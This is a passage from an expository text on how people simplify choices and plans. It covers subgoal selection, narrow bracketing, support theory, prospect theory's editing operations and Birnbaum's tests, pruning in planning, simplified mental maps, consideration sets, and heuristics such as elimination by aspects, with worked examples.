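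Let *Z* be the set of subgoals a person has available, *s* the place where they are and *g* their destination. *R*(*s*, *z*) is the expected value of planning a route from *s* to *z* and following it, which is minus the number of places on the route and minus the time spent planning. The value of the best plan from *s* is then

$$V_Z(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \left\{ R(s,z) + V_Z(z) \right\}$$

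with a value of zero at the destination. In words, the person picks whichever next stop gives the best total for the rest of the trip, and may go straight to *g*. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest value averaged over all the trips the person might have to make.

Whether a subgoal is good therefore depends on how the person searches. Someone who checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on, saves effort by splitting a trip at its midpoint. For someone who wanders at random, having to reach the midpoint first makes the search longer, because they would probably find the destination by a route that doesn't pass through the midpoint.

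The researchers tested the theory on 806 people, using 30 networks of eight places. Participants first made trips through a network, seeing only the links from their current place. Later they answered questions such as which place they would visit on the way from one place to another. The theory predicted their answers better than two rivals. In one, people divide a network to describe the best routes as briefly as possible, and in the other, they look for clusters of closely connected places. The version of the theory that predicted best assumed a systematic search that looks a little deeper each time.

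A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted people's choices even better. It measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, and people tended to choose places that scored highly on it. The researchers had added short trips to separate a place's centrality from how often people visited it. The number of visits predicted the answers less well, so people weren't just naming the places they had visited most.

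The evidence that people used these subgoals while travelling is weaker. When several routes were equally short, people had passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The difference is statistically reliable but small. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, though perhaps people who were good at the task found it easier to name them. The instructions suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment can't show how often people set them unprompted.

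*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two equally long paths through a maze with the structure of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They preferred the path that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places, which suggests that they had divided the maze into parts without being asked for a subgoal.

It remains unclear how people find good subgoals. Comparing all possible sets of subgoals would take more work than solving the task, and calculating betweenness exactly means finding the shortest routes between every pair of places. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) used neural networks to test whether the preference could develop through practice alone. They trained the networks to find shortest paths, showing them equally short alternatives equally often. The networks still came to favour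 paths through places with high betweenness, even in some graphs not used in training. Networks trained on random paths did not develop this preference. The effects were small, and neural networks may learn differently from people, but the result shows that a learner can acquire the preference without calculating betweenness.

Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, describe a different kind of learning, in which people learn to predict what will happen over the next several steps, giving less weight to more distant events. Events that tend to follow one another can then form a subtask, such as making the sauce for a plate of spaghetti.

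### Decisions taken one at a time

A traveller who picks a poor subgoal will usually notice the detour. When people split up a set of decisions, each choice can look sensible even if the combination is plainly bad. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions on the same page and asked them to look at both before answering. The first was between

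- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and otherwise nothing

and the second was between

- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise nothing.

In the first decision, 84 per cent took the sure gain, and in the second, 87 per cent took the gamble. Prospect theory predicts this, since it describes most people as cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. 73 per cent chose both A and D, and only 3 per cent chose both B and C.

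Choosing A and D gives a certain $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, which amounts to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Choosing B and C gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. B and C dominate A and D because the odds are the same and every outcome is $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

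Tversky and Kahneman then ran a version with real money on 126 new people, dividing the amounts by 50 and letting one participant in ten play the gambles they had chosen. Sixty per cent still chose the worse pair, and 6 per cent chose the better one. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people treat many real decisions separately. They pointed out that combining the options here was fairly easy, whereas an investor choosing a portfolio could hardly do it without a computer or some other aid.

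Economists call this narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer applies the same preferences to each decision separately, while a broad bracketer applies them to the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). They used real stakes of up to £10 and imaginary ones of up to £1,000 in London, and imaginary stakes of up to $1,000 in a survey of the American public. Some participants saw two separate decisions, and others chose among the four possible combinations.

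| Setting | How people saw the options | Number of people | Chose the worse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, small real stakes | Separately | 53 | 28% |
| London, small imaginary stakes | Separately | 44 | 34% |
| London, large imaginary stakes | Separately | 48 | 54% |
| London, small real stakes | Combined | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, large imaginary stakes | Separately | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, large imaginary stakes | Combined | 86 | 6% |

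In London, with small real stakes, the error was less common than in 1981, and it disappeared when people saw the combined results. The researchers had told participants about their £22 attendance fee a day in advance so that any losses would feel like losing their own money.

The 28 per cent figure may undercount narrow bracketers, because one who likes gambling will choose B and D, which isn't a dominated pair. To separate narrow bracketing from people's attitudes to risk, the researchers fitted a statistical model and estimated that 89 per cent of choices were narrowly bracketed. The model assumes that everyone has the same risk preferences, so the exact figure deserves caution.

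In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) studied decisions about investing, sharing money and shopping, using tests that don't need that assumption. They found that 40 to 43 per cent of people chose consistently with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. Many people fitted neither pattern exactly, but narrow bracketing still described their choices much better than broad bracketing did.

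Rabin and Weizsäcker's other examples were less clear-cut. In one, both pairs gave a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000, but the worse pair otherwise broke even while the better pair won $100. Half of the respondents who saw the decisions separately chose the worse pair, but so did 29 per cent of those who saw the combinations. Bracketing can't explain the second figure, and the researchers had no good explanation for it.

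They also worked out when it is safe to make decisions separately. Suppose a person would give up as much as $30 of a gamble's average value to avoid its risk, but at most $10 to avoid the risk of a second gamble that is the same except that every outcome is $1,000 higher. If the person can choose between the first gamble and a sure amount $25 below its average, they take the sure amount. If they can choose between the second gamble and a sure amount $15 below its average, they take the gamble. With the opposite choices, they would have faced exactly the same risk and given up $15 instead of $25, leaving them $10 better off whatever happened.

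Any narrow bracketer can end up choosing a dominated combination if their caution changes when all the outcomes rise or fall by the same amount. If their caution never changes, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, and the gambles are independent, the best choice in one decision doesn't depend on the results of another. Such a person can decide one thing at a time without ever choosing a dominated combination. Most economists doubt that many people have preferences like this. The proof shows that for everyone else, some pair of decisions would lead to a dominated combination. It doesn't show how often people face such pairs, so it doesn't establish how much they lose through narrow bracketing in ordinary life.

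### Listing the ways something can happen

Splitting an event into its possible causes changes people's estimates of how likely it is, though not its actual likelihood. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, with a branch for each type of fault, to work out how a complex system could fail. This one had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, and gave "all other problems" about 8 per cent.

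Other participants saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those faults now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47 per cent but rose only to 14. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake, giving "all other problems" about 22 per cent when the full diagram implied 44. The researchers also found that a fault seemed more important when they divided its branch into two.

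In the participants' defence, a person who trusts whoever drew the diagram may reasonably suppose that any missing causes are rare. This is plausible for people who know little about cars, but less so for mechanics, who had plenty of their own experience to rely on.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory*. In probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. In support theory, people judge descriptions. Each description *A* has a degree of support *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability that *A* rather than *B* is true is

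$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Now suppose that *A* covers two cases, *A*₁ and *A*₂, that can't both be true. The theory assumes that

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) = s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

so naming the cases, or unpacking the event, can raise its support but never lower it. Tversky and Koehler gave two reasons. A list reminds people of cases they might have overlooked, and it makes each case more prominent.

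In one study, Stanford students estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to each of several causes. They put natural causes at 58 per cent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73. The single estimate for unnatural causes was 32 per cent, while the separate estimates added up to 53.

Unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes of death but less accurate for unnatural ones. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so a total of 73 per cent was closer to the truth than 58. For unnatural causes, 32 per cent was already far too high, and unpacking increased the error. Naming more cases can correct an estimate that is too low, but not one that is too high.

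Doctors' judgements show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to a group of physicians. Some estimated the chances of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50 per cent on average. Others, whose list named three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, though these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". A doctor working from a short list might therefore stop investigating too soon.

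Later experiments contradicted the claim that unpacking never lowers an estimate. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues varied which cases of an event they named, always adding a phrase to cover the rest. Naming typical cases made little difference, but naming unusual ones made the whole event seem less likely. They suggested that people judge a broad category such as "disease" by its typical examples, and that a list of unusual diseases draws attention away from the common ones.

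## What do people leave out before they choose?

People can simplify a choice by splitting it into parts, which keeps all of its content, or by leaving some of the content out. A graduate comparing two jobs in the same city, for example, doesn't think about rent. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people choosing between gambles first edit them into a simpler form, then evaluate what remains. Planners do something similar when they ignore whole sequences of moves or parts of a map, as do shoppers when they ignore most of the brands on a shelf.

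### Six ways to edit a gamble

Kahneman and Tversky wrote (3,000, .25) for a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and otherwise nothing. They described six editing operations.

Coding turns final sums of money into gains and losses. A person with £1,000 who has an even chance of ending the day with £900 or £1,200 treats this as an even chance of losing £100 or gaining £200, and leaves the £1,000 out of the decision. Tversky and Kahneman showed how much this can matter in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a further $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Seventy-two per cent took the $100. They asked 128 people to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and 64 per cent gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending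 up $400 richer and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer.

Combination adds the chances of identical outcomes, so (200, .25; 200, .25) becomes (200, .50). Segregation sets aside whatever the person will get in any case, so (300, .80; 200, .20) becomes a certain 200 plus (100, .80). Neither operation changes the chance of ending up with any given sum.

In cancellation, people drop any outcome that two gambles share with the same probability. For example, (200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30) and (200, .20; 150, .50; −100, .30) both offer a 20 per cent chance of 200, so the choice between them shrinks to (100, .50; −50, .30) against (150, .50; −100, .30).

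Simplification means rounding, as when someone treats (101, .49) as an even chance of 100, or ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes. The remaining operation, detection of dominance, is a quick scan for options that are worse in some respect and better in none. A person offered (100, .50; 20, .50) and (100, .50; 10, .50) rejects the second without evaluating either one.

### The isolation effect

Cancellation can remove a whole stage of a gamble. Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game to 141 people in their Problem 10. The first stage had a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing. Players who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Seventy-eight per cent chose the certain 3,000.

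Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives a .25 chance of 3,000 and a .20 chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people those odds in a single stage, most preferred the chance of 4,000. People disregard what the options have in common and concentrate on what distinguishes them, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect. A choice can therefore depend on which parts people see as common.

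In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the comparison with prizes of $30 and $45, and one participant in ten played for real. In the two-stage game, 74 per cent took the "certain" $30, but only 42 per cent preferred the $30 when they saw the same final odds in one stage. Tversky and Kahneman considered whether regret might explain the difference. Someone who gambles at the second stage and loses knows that the other option would have paid, whereas a loser in the one-stage version can't be sure. When they changed the problems so that every version offered the same opportunity for regret, the effect was just as strong.

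Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in doctors. They asked 72 physicians at a medical meeting to choose treatments for a 40-year-old man who would otherwise die within a month. In one case, the choice was between a 20 per cent chance of living about 30 more years and a 25 per cent chance of living about 18, and 68 per cent chose the smaller chance of the longer life. In another case, there was a 25 per cent chance that his tumour was treatable. If it was, one treatment gave him an 80 per cent chance of living 30 years and the other gave him a certain 18. This time 68 per cent chose the 18 years, although each treatment gave the patient the same overall chances as before.

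People can ignore the shared stage without error, since the independence axiom allows it. Their choices are inconsistent because they ignore the 75 per cent chance of failure when it is presented as a separate stage, but not when it is already included in the odds.

Leonard Savage considered two problems devised by Maurice Allais. In the first, he chose a certain $500,000 over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, he chose a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 over an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these answers break the independence axiom. Savage then pictured each option as 100 numbered tickets. In both problems, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes. Crossing them out leaves the same choice twice: $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, or nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500,000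 on tickets 2 to 11. He changed his answer to the second problem and considered his original answer an error.

### Dominance in plain sight and in disguise

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether people detect dominance. They used lotteries in which the colour of a marble drawn from a box decides the prize.

| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
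| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$30 | 1%: −$15 | 2%: −$15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$30 | none | 3%: −$15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: +$45 | 1%: −$10 | none | 2%: −$15 |

Lottery B is at least as good as lottery A whichever colour of marble is drawn, and all 88 people offered this pair chose B. Lottery C is A with the blue and yellow marbles merged, and D is B with the red and green ones merged, so D is better than C by as much as B is better than A. Yet 58 per cent of 124 people chose C. A green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, and C has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has one winning colour and two losing ones.

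When asked what each lottery was worth to them, most people put a higher cash value on C, even though D is worth 20 cents more on average. If they simply didn't care about so small a difference, they should have split about evenly. Tversky and Kahneman compared the result to a visual illusion in which one line looks longer than another until somebody draws a frame around both.

Kahneman and Tversky called merging the marbles "combination". It is supposed to simplify a choice, but here it hid the fact that would have settled it.

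### The trouble with editing

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1979 that people's choices can depend on the order in which they edit the options. Suppose someone must choose between a 50% chance of winning 104 and a 50% chance of winning 96. If they first check whether one option dominates the other, they choose the chance at 104. If they round first, both options become a 50% chance of winning 100, and they have no reason to prefer either.

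Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a choice between two gambles. The first offers a 20% chance of winning 500 and a 49% chance of winning 101, and the second offers a 15% chance of 500 and a 51% chance of 99. Anyone who rounds the smaller prize in each gamble to a 50% chance of 100 sees that the first gamble dominates. Without the rounding, the second gamble's slightly better chance of its smaller prize seems to count in its favour, and the person may weigh the two up.

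Prospect theory has six editing operations but no rule for when people use each, so it can fit almost any choice. If people don't edit Allais's problems, the theory's formula predicts the choices that most of them make. If they split the outcomes and cancel the common tickets, as Savage did, the theory predicts that they will choose consistently. Birnbaum (2018) makes this criticism, pointing out that the original theory can make the same predictions as expected utility theory if it invokes combination and cancellation, but then it no longer predicts the paradox it became famous for explaining.

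Kahneman and Tversky had tried to guard against this by using only problems with nothing left to edit, or with only one plausible edited version. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it helps less with a mortgage or an insurance policy, where people could edit the choice in dozens of ways.

Prospect theory couldn't easily do without editing. The 1979 formula overweights small probabilities, so a 1 per cent chance of winning $45 and a separate 6 per cent chance of winning the same amount together count for more than a single 7 per cent chance. Without editing, the formula can rank a dominated gamble above a better one. Kahneman and Tversky avoided the worst of these predictions by assuming that people discard plainly dominated options before the formula applies.

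Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, repaired the formula instead. In the new version, the weight of a gain depends on the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing strictly better, rather than on the gain's own probability alone. Splitting a 7 per cent chance into 1 and 6 per cent now changes nothing, and the formula never ranks a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it. The theory therefore no longer needed to assume that people remove dominated gambles in an editing step, an assumption that some critics had disliked. But Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the repaired version couldn't explain why people choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see. It correctly predicts the choice between A and B, but not the one between C and D. They kept a preliminary phase, which they now called framing, and admitted that nobody had a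 formal theory of it.

### Birnbaum's tests

The American psychologist Michael Birnbaum tested combination and cancellation directly. In one of his problems, people choose which of two urns to draw a ticket from:

- Urn I has 90 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $14 and 5 worth $12.
- Urn J has 85 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $90 and 10 worth $12.

Urn I dominates urn J because it has more $96 tickets and has $14 tickets in place of five of J's $12 tickets. Even so, about 70 per cent of undergraduates chose J.

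Birnbaum then split the entries. He listed urn I as 85 tickets worth $96, another 5 worth $96, 5 worth $14 and 5 worth $12, and urn J's ten $12 tickets as two lots of five. Compared line by line, I is now visibly as good as J or better. A person who automatically combined identical prizes would see no difference between the long and short descriptions. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, compared results for two such pairs of urns in four formats. Between 61 and 86 per cent of people chose the dominated urn when the description was short, and between 6 and 21 per cent when it was split.

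For cancellation, Birnbaum used choices such as this one, where both gambles have an 80 per cent chance of paying $2:

- Safe: a 10 per cent chance of $44 and a 10 per cent chance of $40
- Risky: a 10 per cent chance of $98 and a 10 per cent chance of $10.

He then changed the shared prize from $2 to $110. People tend to prefer the safe gamble when the shared prize is $2 and the risky one when it is $110. If they cancelled what the gambles share, they would choose the same way in both problems. The result is also a problem for the 1992 theory, which allows the shared prize to matter but, with the weights needed to explain Allais's choices, predicts a switch in the opposite direction.

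Birnbaum's explanation is that people attend more to a prize when it appears on more lines. In his model, the weight of a branch (one line of the description) grows more slowly than its probability. With his usual settings, splitting a branch into two equal halves raises its total weight by 23 per cent before any further adjustment. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect when they divided a branch of their fault tree in two.

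Defenders of prospect theory replied, among other things, that Birnbaum's way of presenting the gambles made editing too hard. Kathleen Johnson and Jay-Lee Longbottom, his co-authors in 2008, disagreed with him on this point and designed displays that they were confident would change the results. In one, bar charts showed the chance of each prize. In another, the tickets stood in two columns, so that anyone could mentally cross out the 17 tickets worth $96 and the one worth $12 that both urns contained. That left $96 and $14 in one urn and $90 and $12 in the other. Of the 408 people who saw the columns, 81 per cent still chose the dominated urn, a higher share than with plain text.

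Other critics suggested that features of the gambles had prompted people to use a different shortcut. Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, tested choices without those features, including gambles with nearly equal average pay-offs, and the results still went against prospect theory. Small samples do not easily explain the findings either, since Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, drew on four studies with 3,440 participants. His 2008 review of the evidence covered more than a dozen different tests.

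Tversky and Kahneman's own defence was broader. They wrote in 1992 that theories of choice are at best approximate, because people build their preferences as they go along, using shortcuts that depend on how a problem is presented. They thought these shortcuts "do not readily lend themselves to formal analysis". They may well be right, but defending editing this way gives up most of its power to predict choices.

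The two sides disagreed less about the facts than they seemed to. Using urns, Birnbaum reproduced what Tversky and Kahneman found with marbles, that people avoid a dominated option when they can see the dominance and often take it when they can't. His evidence counts against the idea that people routinely use combination and cancellation, but they may still cancel sometimes, as Savage did with his tickets and most players do with a separate first stage. These errors also cost little. Urns I and J are both worth about $87 on average, and urn I is worth only 40 cents more.

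### Cutting branches off a plan

The sequences of moves a plan could follow form the branches of a tree. Computer scientists have methods that discard only the branches that can't contain the best sequence, but these require a lot of computing, and information that people rarely have. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied a cruder way of pruning, in which people stop thinking through a sequence as soon as it reaches a large loss.

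Forty-six volunteers learned to move among six boxes on a screen, using two keys that led from each box to two other boxes. They started the main task only after they could reach a target box in nine out of ten practice trials. They then planned sequences of two to eight moves, with up to 256 possible sequences. Most moves won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence, but a few caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group.

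When the loss was 140 pence, a person could ignore everything beyond it and still find a best sequence, because at least one always avoided the loss. When the loss was smaller, the best sequence sometimes passed through it to a larger gain, and a person who stopped looking ahead at the loss would miss that sequence.

The researchers modelled this by giving a move *a* in box *s* the value

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

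where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate pay-off, *s*′ is the next box and γ is the chance that the person stops thinking at that point. They estimated one γ for moves with a large loss and another for all other moves. Suppose one path loses 70 and then wins 140, and another wins 20 twice. The first is better, by 70 to 40. But for someone with a 50 per cent chance of stopping at the loss, it is worth −70 + 0.5 × 140, which is zero. If the same person has a 20 per cent chance of stopping after an ordinary move, the second path is worth 36, and they take it.

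A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their moves. The best model, which included pruning and a tendency to head for boxes that had usually led to rewards, predicted 91 per cent. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

Dislike of losses alone doesn't seem to explain this. The participants treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but that isn't enough to reverse the example above, where the first path would still be worth −98 + 140 = 42. Across the experiment, Huys and colleagues found that including pruning improved the model even after they had allowed for people's sensitivity to losses, and that adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve it.

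People pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't. The researchers concluded that pruning is a reflex, and compared it to pigeons that keep pecking a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Also, someone who stops thinking at a loss is unlikely to find out what comes after it, so people may have been able to adapt even though they didn't.

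People did not prune after every large loss. They often accepted one at the start of a short sequence when a bigger gain followed, but avoided the same loss when it came later in a long sequence. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, though all the volunteers were healthy. The researchers had also predicted a link with neuroticism but did not find one.

### Planning on a simplified map

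Pruning removes possible actions from a plan but leaves the planner's picture of the world intact. People may simplify that picture too. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to drag a coffee table across a living room. They picture the table moving but leave out the sofa, so they back into it while following a plan that would have worked in the room they pictured.

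Ho and colleagues call such a mental picture a construal, and they propose a rule for how much to include. Let *c* be the set of things in the construal, π*c* the best plan for someone who believes that nothing else exists, and *U* the result of following that plan in the real world. The value of the construal is then

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where |*c*| is the number of things included. The sofa is worth a place in the picture if leaving it out would spoil the plan by more than the cost of thinking about it.

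To test this, the researchers showed 161 people twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. The whole maze was visible, so there was nothing to discover, and people could move a dot to the goal by any route. Afterwards they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The theory predicted the ratings. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's probability that an obstacle belonged in the construal. The increase was nearly as large, 0.11, when people gave their ratings after planning but before moving, so they weren't just reporting what they had bumped into.

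To test the rival explanation that people notice whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it, like a blocked bridge that rules out the shorter way to town. They also used a stricter memory test, showing 78 people two obstacles and asking which had been in the maze. The theory predicted the answers. When the researchers combined it with ten other predictors, including visual cues and measures based on how people search for a route, removing the theory worsened the fit more than removing any of the others.

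These results concern what people remember, which is indirect evidence of what they thought about. As with subgoals, comparing every possible construal (128 for seven obstacles) would take more work than solving the maze. Ho and colleagues deliberately left open how people find a good construal.

In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming (2025) found that the obstacles people include when they plan a route through a maze depend partly on where those obstacles are. Attention spreads to neighbouring obstacles, and people formed useful simplified mental pictures of the maze more easily when the important obstacles lay on the same side. This counts against the idea that people include each obstacle based only on its relevance to the route.

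Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that avoids comparing construals. The planner starts to imagine a route, looks ahead to where it is heading, and adds an object to the mental map only when this search shows that the object matters. The planner then continues imagining the route with the updated map. In computer tests, the procedure stored only a small share of the objects and still made useful predictions. A planner can therefore simplify while planning, with little extra computation, instead of having to solve a separate problem first.

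### Shortlists

Shoppers leave out whole options. Since the late 1960s, consumer researchers have distinguished the brands on sale from the few a person seriously considers, which they call the consideration set. A supermarket may stock thirty shampoos, but most customers compare only a handful.

John Hauser and Birger Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, explained short lists by the effort of considering each brand. A shopper should add another brand only if the expected improvement in the best choice on the list is worth more than that effort. Suppose each brand's value to the shopper is equally likely to fall anywhere from £0 to £10. The best of *n* brands is then worth 10*n*/(*n* + 1) pounds on average. A second brand adds £1.67, a third 83p, a fourth 50p and a fifth 33p. If the shopper values the effort of considering a brand at 60p, the list should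 stop at three. Stigler reasoned similarly about second-hand cars, and Simon's objection to his reasoning applies here too.

People often leave out options that fail a simple cut-off or don't come to mind. A shopper may drop every phone above £300, the first step in the rule called elimination by aspects, or may never think of a brand. Prakash Nedungadi (1990), in *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, found that reminding people of a brand could make them more likely to choose it without changing their opinion of it. A shopper can therefore choose a product they like less because the one they prefer didn't come to mind.

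Economists who infer preferences from purchases can't assume that a shopper who never buys a certain tea has considered and rejected it, because the shopper may never have noticed it. In *Revealed Attention*, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay (2012) worked out when choices can distinguish the two cases. They assumed that removing an item a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other items they notice. Suppose a diner orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta, but orders pasta when steak is unavailable. If the diner had overlooked the steak, removing it would have changed nothing, so they must have noticed it the first time. They therefore prefer the fish to the steak. The choices don't show whether they also prefer the fish to the pasta, because they may not have noticed the pasta until the steak was gone.

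## Which simple rules do people use to pick an option?

Suppose a tenant has cut a long list of flats down to four and must pick one. The tenant scores each flat out of ten on rent, size, commute and noise. Higher scores are better, so a 10 for rent means very cheap and a 10 for noise means very quiet. The bottom row gives each attribute's weight, or how much it matters to the tenant.

| Flat | Rent | Size | Commute | Noise |
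|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weight | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

### Five rules on the same flats

Weighted adding is the textbook method from the ten-jobs example. Flat A gets 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 70. Flat B gets 61, flat C 57 and flat D 54, so the tenant takes flat A. Shah and Oppenheimer, in *Heuristics Made Easy* (2008), divide this work into five tasks: finding the relevant attributes, learning the scores, deciding the weights, combining scores with weights, and comparing the totals. They argue that every heuristic makes at least one of these tasks easier.

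With the equal-weight rule, the tenant adds the scores without deciding how much weight each attribute deserves. Flat B wins with 28, ahead of A with 24, D with 21 and C with 18. *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks* (Bhatia, 2015) describes an even simpler rule, which is to count the attributes on which each option is best. Flat B wins again, because it is best for size and noise, while A is best only for commute and C only for rent.

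A tenant who uses the lexicographic rule takes flat C because it scores best on rent, the most important attribute. The tenant needs only four of the sixteen scores but ends up with the smallest and noisiest flat and the longest commute.

The conjunctive rule is a form of satisficing that accepts an option only if it meets a minimum standard on every attribute. If the tenant wants at least 5 on each, flats A and C fail on size and flat B fails on rent. Flat D passes, although weighted adding ranks it last. Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making*, which reproduces definitions from a textbook by Reid Hastie and Robyn Dawes, also lists a disjunctive rule, which accepts an option with one outstanding attribute. Under this rule, a tenant who wants a 9 on any attribute can take flat A for its commute.

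In elimination by aspects, the tenant picks an attribute, sets a cut-off, discards every flat that misses it, and repeats with another attribute until one flat is left. With cut-offs of 5, flat D survives every round and is chosen. With cut-offs of 6, no flat passes on everything, so the choice depends on the order of the attributes. A tenant who starts with rent discards B, finds that size and noise don't separate the other three, and then chooses A based on commute. Starting with noise immediately leaves only B.

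### Tversky's formula for elimination

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, turned this procedure into a theory of probabilities. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a rent score of at least 6. At each stage the person picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up, and discards the options without it. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of choosing option *x* from the set *T* is

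$$P(x,T) = \sum_{\alpha \in K_x} \frac{u(\alpha)}{\sum_{\beta \in K} u(\beta)} \, P(x,T_\alpha)$$

*K* is the set of aspects that some but not all of the options in *T* have, since an aspect they all share can't eliminate any of them. *K*ₓ contains the aspects in *K* that *x* has, and *u*(α) is the importance of aspect α. The fraction is the chance that the person picks α next. *T*α is the set of options left after the person picks α, and *P*(*x*, *T*α) is the chance that the person ends up choosing *x* from that set. When *x* is the only option left, its probability is 1.

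In the flat example, an aspect is a score of at least 6, and the weights in the table serve as *u*. The tenant starts with rent 4 times in 10, which always leads to A. The tenant starts with commute 3 times in 10, which leaves A and B. Of the remaining aspects, A has rent, with a weight of 4, and B has size and noise, with a combined weight of 3, so the tenant then picks A four-sevenths of the time. Overall, the tenant picks A with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/7, or about 57 per cent, picks B the other 43 per cent of the time, and never picks C or D.

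Elimination by aspects also handles options that are nearly alike. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, use an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose a shopper choosing between a Beethoven record and a Debussy record picks Beethoven 52 per cent of the time, and the shop then adds an equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony. If each record had a fixed strength and drew customers in proportion to it, the two Beethoven records would take 34 per cent each and Debussy 32. Under elimination by aspects, a shopper who cares little about the orchestra usually chooses the composer first. The two Beethoven records then split the 52 per cent, and Debussy, still at about 48, becomes the most popular record.

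Tversky saw a danger in a method so easy to follow and defend. He described a television advertisement for a computer school in which the announcer used two dozen eggs and one walnut to represent the competing schools. The announcer named one desirable feature after another, removing the eggs that lacked it, until only the walnut was left. An advertiser who chooses the features can make almost any product win, because the viewer never considers the rejected products' advantages.

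### Preferences that go in circles

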